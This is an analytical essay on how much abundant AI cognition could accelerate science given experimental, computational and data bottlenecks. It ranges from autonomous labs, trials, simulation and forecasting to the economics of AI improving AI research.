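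The best-known dispute about these laboratories concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders and heat them in furnaces, and its software identifies the product from the way it scatters X-rays. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The targets were compounds that computers had predicted would be stable, and the A-Lab tried about 350 recipes, or about 20 a day.

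In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The predictions often placed two metals at separate, regular positions in a crystal. In real samples, the metals probably shared those positions at random, and chemists already knew many of the resulting disordered compounds. Leeman and colleagues thought this explained two thirds of the claimed successes. They also found that the software had analysed the X-ray patterns poorly.

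Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could do a better analysis but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He has a case on that narrower point, because the robots ran hundreds of syntheses with little help. The critics have the better argument about discovery, because making 20 samples a day is of little use if the laboratory can't identify them. The A-Lab's weak point was interpretation, which is cognitive work, so a better model might have caught the error before publication.

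Unexpected faults are another problem. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that failed for six months because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish that nobody had told it to look for. DeBardeleben expects self-driving laboratories to help most where people can standardise samples and procedures, and least where a field depends on unique observations or large facilities.

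### How better thinking could shorten the wait

Blekhman argues from Amdahl's law that AI will hardly speed up science until institutions change. He supposes that reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take only 5 per cent of a project. He describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The rest of the gain came from measures such as keeping its own mice, getting protocols approved in advance and having vets on standby.

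This is a good argument against expecting much from a chatbot in an unchanged laboratory. But the 5 per cent leaves out data analysis, interpretation and writing, and Capable's example also suggests that much of the delay in biology is time spent in queues, which money can remove. The stronger objection to Blekhman is that better thinkers would change the experiments themselves. People have already changed experiments in four ways, with varying success.

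One is to choose experiments better, as machine learning did in the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed. In medicine, choosing the right patients can have a similar effect. Suppose a cancer drug helps only the quarter of patients whose tumours carry a certain mutation. In a trial of all patients, the average benefit is a quarter as large, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many people, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average benefit. Testing for the mutation first means screening four people for each one enrolled, which is still far less work.

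*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared cancer drugs developed in this personalised way with others. Their clinical phase took a median of 58.8 months, nearly three years less than the 93.5 months for the other drugs. The personalised drugs may also have been better in other ways, so patient selection may not explain the whole difference.

Another option is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Since the 1990s, regulators have approved HIV drugs because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to count deaths. In the United States, a drug can get accelerated approval based on such a measurement. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that this saves about three years of clinical development. However, *Clinical development and marketing application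 review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that, among drugs for rare diseases that had other help from the regulator, those with accelerated approval took a median of 7.2 years, no less time than those without it. The lung cancer drug adagrasib was an exception, taking only 2.9 years.

A surrogate can also be wrong. Doctors once gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats predicted death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial of this practice. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. AI could suggest many new surrogates from medical records, but researchers would still have to check each one against what eventually happened to patients. If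 the records don't already show that, researchers must wait for the disease to run its course.

Some trials can be made much faster by enrolling more people at once. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease, and the number of cases grows with both the number of volunteers and the length of the trial. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reported 170 cases among more than 43,000 people, 162 of them in the placebo group. The trial took under four months. With a tenth as many volunteers and the same rate of infection, it would have taken about three years. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that the fastest Covid vaccines completed clinical development in eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years for medicines against infections.

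That speed depended on enormous spending and a virus that was infecting people everywhere. Even so, no number of volunteers could have shown in four months whether protection lasted two years. The slowest medicine in the same comparison, the antibiotic oritavancin, took 223 months, partly because its makers had to change the manufacturing process several times.

New tools may help the most, because they shorten the wait in every later project that uses them. According to McCarty, the cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, halving about every 14 months. He also suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, to take a day or two off experiments that copy DNA in bacteria. In materials science, Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated system that, unlike the robotic chemist, speeds up the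 physical step itself, heating samples into solid materials in 10 minutes instead of two to six hours.

Tools also have limits, though. The cost of making DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years but has not fallen since 2020. Cheap sequencing has also given biologists far more data than they can interpret, and they still don't know what hundreds of *E. coli*'s genes do. Interpreting that data is an obvious use for abundant machine cognition.

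In physics, designing an instrument may soon take much less time than building it. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes an algorithm that searched for new ways to detect the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. It found dozens of designs that beat the best human plans in simulation, but nobody has built one. LIGO, the observatory that first detected such ripples, picked up its first signal 21 years after construction began in 1994.

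## What can be learned without new experiments: simulation and existing data

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari's detector designs are credible even without a prototype, because physicists understand light and mirrors well enough to simulate such instruments. Waiting for experiments limits a faster thinker, but some of that waiting is unnecessary when a calculation can replace the experiment or when someone has already made the measurement for another purpose. How much machines could discover this way depends on how much computing the simulations need and how much people have missed in existing data.

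Simulation is better than experiment when researchers know the governing equations and have enough computing power to solve them, and the experiment would be slow, costly, dangerous or impossible. Two galaxies take hundreds of millions of years to merge, but astronomers can simulate a merger in days.

Even a rough simulation can reduce the number of experiments needed. DeBardeleben notes that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach a laboratory. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate materials work, a laboratory test costs $1,000 and a simulation costs $10. Testing everything in the laboratory costs $1 million. If the simulation passes nine of the ten good materials and 5 per cent of the bad ones, the laboratory tests about 59 materials, and the total cost, including simulations, is about $69,000. If it passes 30 per cent of the bad ones, the total rises to about $316,000.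 The saving therefore depends mostly on the simulation's accuracy, which researchers can establish only by comparing its results with real measurements.

### A trillion steps for one millisecond

Molecular dynamics, the standard way to simulate the movement of proteins, can be extremely slow even though each step is simple. The program calculates the force *F* on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and starts again. For an atom of mass *m* at position *x*, a common version of the rule is

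*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) + (*F*/*m*) × Δ*t*²

The time step Δ*t* must be much shorter than the fastest motion in the molecule, or the errors grow until the simulated molecule flies apart. Bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a step lasts about one femtosecond. Some proteins take a millisecond or longer to fold, and simulating one millisecond takes about 10¹² steps.

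These steps must run one after another because each starts from the positions the last one produced. Dividing the atoms among more processors shortens each step, but only until the processors spend longer exchanging data than calculating. At a tenth of a millisecond per step, 10¹² steps take a little over three years. Holding the bonds to hydrogen atoms rigid allows steps two to four times as long, but the simulation still needs hundreds of billions of steps.

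In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (2010), Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues reported simulating one millisecond of a small protein's motion. They used Anton, a supercomputer with chips designed for such simulations. Anton simulated somewhat more than ten microseconds a day, so the full millisecond took a couple of months, billions of times longer than the real motion. The simulation was still worth running because no instrument can follow every atom in a moving protein.

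Running many copies of a simulation sometimes helps. A protein may spend nearly all its time waiting for a chance jolt to carry it over an energy barrier, then cross quickly. If the average wait is *τ* and *N* copies run independently, the first crossing comes after about *τ*/*N*. A thousand copies simulated for a microsecond each would then show what one copy shows in a millisecond. But if the protein has to cross ten barriers in a row, the copies can shorten each wait, but the protein still has to cross the barriers in order.

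### The price of accuracy in chemistry

Most molecular dynamics programs treat chemical bonds roughly as springs. Predicting whether a bond will form or break requires quantum mechanics, and the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the molecule.

| Method | Work grows as | Doubling the molecule multiplies the work by | A computer 1,000 times faster can handle a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
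| Density functional theory | *N*³ | 8 | 10 times larger |
| Hartree–Fock | *N*⁴ | 16 | 5.6 times larger |
| Second-order perturbation theory | *N*⁵ | 32 | 4.0 times larger |
| Coupled cluster with pairs of electrons (CCSD) | *N*⁶ | 64 | 3.2 times larger |
| The same with an estimate for triples (CCSD(T)) | *N*⁷ | 128 | 2.7 times larger |

These are the textbook rates, but chemists can get lower ones for large molecules by ignoring interactions between distant electrons. Accuracy doesn't always increase with the amount of computation, since density functional theory is often more accurate than Hartree–Fock. But CCSD(T), which chemists often treat as the standard for accuracy, requires the most computation of the methods in the table.

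An exact answer within a given set of orbitals (the regions electrons can occupy) takes far more computation, because the calculation has to consider every way of placing the electrons. With 20 electrons and 20 orbitals there are about 34 billion arrangements. With 40 of each there are about 2 × 10²², so doubling the problem multiplies the work by more than 500 billion. Faster computers can't keep up with that growth, but a better approximation, which would take cognitive labour to find, might avoid most of the work.

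Surrogate models are one such shortcut. They learn a fast approximation of a slow simulation or physical process. Kohli (2026), the head of science at Google DeepMind, describes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* how GNoME learned to approximate quantum calculations for crystals. Its training data included 20,000 stable materials known from experiments and 28,000 from conventional computation. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted 380,000 would be stable.

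Kohli's team estimated that GNoME's predictions were worth 800 years of scientific progress, but a stable crystal may be impossible to make or have no use. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the proposed compounds and found "scant evidence" of any that were new, credible and useful at once. GNoME made one step of materials research much faster, but the laboratory work that Kohli agrees must follow is still slow.

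### Chaos and the two-week limit

Some systems are hard to predict even when researchers know the equations and have plenty of computing power. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in 1961, when he restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The simulated weather was chaotic, so the rounding error grew until the new run looked nothing like the old one.

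If every error doubled at the same rate, better instruments could extend a forecast indefinitely, though each extra day would cost more precision. Lorenz argued in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969) that the atmosphere may be worse than that. Errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger scales. In a standard model of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread is proportional to the size of the swirl to the power of two thirds. Each halving of the smallest swirl that instruments can measure therefore adds only 0.63 times as much forecasting time as the halving before. If the first halving adds 5 days, the next adds 3.1 and the one after that 2.0, and the total never passes

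5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

That is close to the two weeks meteorologists usually give as the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar figure with detailed simulations. Cutting today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold extended useful forecasts by up to five days.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit on weather prediction in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. A real forecaster couldn't make these adjustments because they require knowing the later weather. Small errors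 may also grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig found in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) that another AI model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. The two-week limit is an estimate and could be too low, but this experiment is weak evidence against it.

### Processes without a shortcut

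Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argues more broadly in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. If he is right, even a perfect thinker with perfect data would often have to run the simulation in full.

Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. A cell whose left neighbour was white becomes black if it or its right neighbour was black. A cell whose left neighbour was black becomes black only if it and its right neighbour were both white. Starting from one black cell, this produces a pattern whose central column looks random. Nobody had a formula for that column when the book appeared. Wolfram still had no proof in 2019, when he offered $10,000 for one settling whether finding the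 column's *n*th cell takes at least about *n* steps.

Part of the idea is well established. Computer scientists proved in 1965 that some problems cannot be solved in substantially fewer steps than a known method takes. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) showed that if parallel computing offered a large shortcut for a related rule, it would also offer one for every problem that computers can solve in a reasonable number of steps, which most researchers doubt. Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common in nature goes well beyond these results and remains a conjecture.

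Irreducibility also matters less if scientists don't need every detail. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that correctly described the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). The end of a process may also be predictable even if its path is hard to follow, as turned out to be true of protein folding.

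### AlphaFold and the structures it learned from

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein without simulating how it folds. It compares the protein's sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that form its chain, with the sequences of related proteins in other species. Positions that usually change together probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold then predicts where the atoms will be and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

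The 2020 version of AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. A laboratory may need years and hundreds of thousands of dollars to determine one structure, according to Kohli, whereas AlphaFold usually takes minutes or hours. Google DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

These predictions depend on decades of laboratory work. Biologists have collected measured protein structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and AlphaFold's developers could use about 170,000 of them. Even at $100,000 each, those structures would have cost $17 billion. AlphaFold used them to produce more than a thousand predictions for each measured structure, but few other fields have an archive as large, consistent and well checked.

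AlphaFold has had a much smaller effect on later research than on the number of structures. The Innovation Growth Lab found in *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2* (2025) that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner, which could explain some of the difference. AlphaFold also makes such experiments easier, because it can supply the rough model of a protein that crystallographers often need to interpret its X-ray pattern.

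Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallography data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Even the predictions with the highest confidence scores had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about 10 per cent of them were badly wrong. AlphaFold's predictions also give little information about how a protein moves, and a drug company that knows a protein's shape still has to find out whether blocking it helps patients.

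Computer design can still reduce the number of experiments. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent, so a laboratory would test about three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten.

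### An extra day of hurricane warning

Weather forecasting has an archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank. For decades, forecasting centres have combined observations with physical models to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere several times a day. An AI model can learn from these estimates how one state leads to the next, and it can take much longer time steps than a conventional simulation. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps, compared with 2,160 ten-minute steps.

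Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext, appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts (Agence France-Presse, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The model predicts a storm's track and intensity up to 15 days ahead, according to *Google open-sources an AI model it says can help with earlier hurricane* (Washenko, 2026).

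Because weather is chaotic, forecasters want a range of possible outcomes as well as a single best guess. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google DeepMind научился предсказывать опасные ураганы на сутки раньше*, reports that WeatherNext can produce up to 1,000 scenarios for a storm and that it predicted Hurricane Melissa would reach the highest category.

The advantage has continued in practical use. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than every other public model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. Up to 6 September, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead, and roughly matched the center's forecasts of storm strength.

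Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*, put the usual improvement in general weather forecasts at about one day per decade. By that standard, an extra day for hurricane forecasts is a big gain. Those forecasts were far short of the two-week limit, so the extra day doesn't take them past it.

New measurements still help. *WeatherNext 3* reports that AI weather models inherit any bias in the estimates they learn from and can't use the latest observations. It describes a newer model that also uses raw satellite data and learns from weather station readings. The model's rain forecasts were significantly better than those of earlier global models.

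### Connections that nobody has made

AlphaFold and WeatherNext each learned from data that people had gathered for that kind of problem. Machines might also find answers in data gathered for something else. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), and it required no computer model.

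People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers in the cold. Swanson found papers reporting that these patients often had unusually thick blood and sticky platelets. Other papers reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and was the first to propose fish oil as a treatment.

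In *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea on 32 patients. Fish oil extended the average time in the cold before an attack from about 31 to 47 minutes in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but it did not help the others. The trial was small, but it supported Swanson's hypothesis and showed a limit that he had not found through reading.

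Nobody knows how many such connections remain. A model that has read every field should be much better placed to find them than Swanson was, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that useful combinations can go unnoticed for decades. But published findings in medicine are less reliable than theorems. If two findings each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 36 per cent. Longer chains are even less likely to hold, so most hypotheses of this kind need an experiment before anyone should rely on them.

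Sometimes a small new experiment makes a large existing collection useful. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested about 2,300 molecules to see which stopped bacteria growing, and trained a model on the results. They then used the model to search a library of about 6,000 compounds that companies had studied as drugs. Of the 99 compounds it rated highest, 51 stopped the bacteria growing. One of them, which the team named halicin, was an abandoned diabetes drug.

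Agents also have to get the data out of the archive correctly. In a case study that Anthropic published, researchers asked several agents to retrieve sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the agents could use a conventional retrieval program.

### A search for something like CRISPR

The largest public test of this approach came in September 2026, when Anthropic sent about 950 Claude agents to search existing DNA data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents' only instruction was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

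The search covered a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read. They processed 215.6 million tokens, which would take a person reading at average speed nearly four years of eight-hour days.

An agent made the main find during a detour, when it looked at raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern is found in viruses that infect bacteria and resembles CRISPR arrays, which store the guides that direct CRISPR's cuts. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

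Nobody knows what ART does. Published data from one virus showed that RNA copied from the array made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array probably has some function. But the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nothing so far suggests that it can edit genes. Biologists were at a comparable stage with CRISPR in 1987. The agents reached this stage in less than a day, but finding out what the system does will take laboratory work.

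Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the credit. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they had studied the structures since 2022. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggests.

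Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the direction from the company's scientists as only "high-level". The company also denies that it trained Claude on users' conversations or that its biology team could read them, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter while the Copenhagen work is unpublished.

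If Mestre is right, the agents' discovery was not the first, though the pattern was still in public data for anyone to find. It would also mean that people had found it without a swarm of agents, which would suggest that the machines are faster than people but not better at noticing patterns. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the six people who wrote up the result are senior molecular biologists. That may understate what the agent did, since it followed up a pattern nobody had told it to look for. Still, people made the valuable expert judgement to search this family of enzymes.

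### How much evidence a fast mind needs

Some people expect much more from existing data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that people extract only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it would not yet prefer Einstein's theory of gravity to Newton's.

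The arithmetic is sound. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. The calculation also gives a reason to choose experiments carefully. A yes-or-no test with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit, so 20 such tests could be enough. If the researcher could predict each result with 99 per cent confidence, a test would yield only about 0.08 bits on average, so about 250 would be needed.

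But most of the bits in a picture of an apple have nothing to do with gravity. The physicist who blogs as titotal makes a related objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing that a few frames fit too many other theories. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by about a billionth or less. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel might cover a millimetre.

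Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the problem exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under theory A / chance under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pictures, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. More thought can still reveal that one theory is simpler or contradicts itself, and Yudkowsky is right that a thinker can make a lot of progress this way. But thought can't supply the result of a measurement on which two good theories disagree. DeBardeleben says the same of science in general, where no model has access to a measurement that nobody has made.

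### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would provide some evidence on this question. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

What was known in 1911 was enough to develop general relativity, because Einstein did so with much the same knowledge. He already had special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough space. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted.

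That last fact shows how easily data can fit several theories. Some astronomers attributed the discrepancy to unseen matter near the Sun. Asaph Hall showed in 1894 that the discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. General relativity gave the right figure without any such adjustment, which was a strong reason to prefer it even before any new observation.

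A model that passed would have built a theory rather than answered a question somebody had posed, which the mathematical releases of 2026 don't demonstrate. The result could still be hard to interpret. Göttlich and colleagues have trained small models on text from before dates such as 1913, using 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3. A model might fail only because it had too little training data. It might also succeed because that data accidentally included later text, or because the people writing the prompt knew which ideas to mention. Hassabis's example is also a favourable one, since physicists know in hindsight that this problem was ready to be solved.

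Even a successful model would have had to wait for confirmation. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about half the amount his finished theory later gave. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to measure the effect during the 1914 eclipse, but war broke out and Russia interned the astronomers. The measurement that made general relativity famous came from the 1919 eclipse. The theory's equations also allow the universe to expand or contract. No one in 1911 could have worked out which it was doing by thought alone, because astronomers first measured a galaxy's speed in 1912.

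## Whether AI that improves AI escapes these limits

Astronomers had to wait for eclipses, however good their theories were. AI researchers have an advantage because their experiments run on computers, and a successful experiment can produce an AI model that is better at AI research. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop repeating, with each generation of models improving the methods used to train the next. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much each round adds to the next and whether there is enough computing power to test all the ideas. Faster progress in AI would not necessarily transform biology or physics.

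### When progress feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in people, computing power or other outside inputs. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute.

Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past improvements make the next ones easier or harder to find, which is the *φ* in Jones's equation. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which then do more of the research. Economists measure such effects as elasticities, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The total is

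*E* = *φ* + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on the rate of improvement)

Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3 per cent. The loop through capability then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If *φ* is 0.2, *E* is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Progress speeds up if *E* is above 1. If *E* stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of eight months, which is close to the recent pace.

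| *E* | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 | 22.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |

With *E* at 0.5, progress continues but slows toward a halt. At exactly 1, it continues at the same exponential rate. At 1.5, even an unlimited number of doublings takes only about 27 months, so mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite at that point. In reality, something would run short first and pull *E* back down.

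Cunningham and colleagues think a temporary "growth spurt" is likely. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency could at most double. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs.

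### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with data by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the computing power used to train a model has typically added about seven points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

Until recently, AI companies roughly tripled their research effort every year by hiring people and buying chips, and algorithmic efficiency also roughly tripled. Without more hiring and buying, progress could continue at that pace only if the seven extra points of capability tripled research effort. Each point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

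The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not yet clearly help engineers much. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because the survey covers only human labour, while research also needs computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, making labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4 per cent per point.

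Other assumptions give the opposite answer. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Putting 10 into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. The threshold would rise if research effort has lately grown faster than threefold, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The gain per point is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising. This calculation can't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on now, but it does identify the quantities the companies would have to publish to settle the question.

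### Why more researchers may need more chips

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments, and 10 per cent for the final training of the models it released. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

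How serious this would be depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Labour and computing power are substitutes if *σ* is above 1, so plenty of one can replace the other, and complements if it is below 1. Jones's main case, the harmonic mean, has a *σ* of 0.5. In that case, if both inputs matter equally, unlimited labour with a fixed number of chips would at most double research effort.

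*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion driven by software alone depends on whether compute and research labor are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, *φ* + *λ* must be above 1, where *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The evidence on whether AI research meets this condition is mixed. If they are complements, *φ* alone must be above 1. In that case people could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

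They estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on prices. If companies switch readily from people to chips when chips get cheaper relative to wages, the two are substitutes. In symbols, for research compute *K*, number of staff *H*, wage *w* and price of computing *r*,

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

This gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models, and got a *σ* of −0.10. In theory *σ* cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

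The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a thousand times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout this period. In the first model, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, as buyers do when one good can substitute for another. In the second, they were spending more on something that had become expensive when they could have hired more people, which they would do only if people could not replace the experiments.

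Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, which is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training in 2024. The first model has better data but failed a test, because adding the size of the largest models changed its answer when it should not have.

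Researchers can avoid some full-size experiments by testing an idea on small models and predicting how it will work on large ones. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A fixed reduction in test size doesn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model, since the experiments still get bigger as the largest models do. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the number of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

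Some ideas don't work at all on small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only at a larger scale, progress would slow when training runs stopped growing, however many researchers there were. The pattern could also arise because companies expected to build larger models and looked for methods suited to that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found other methods.

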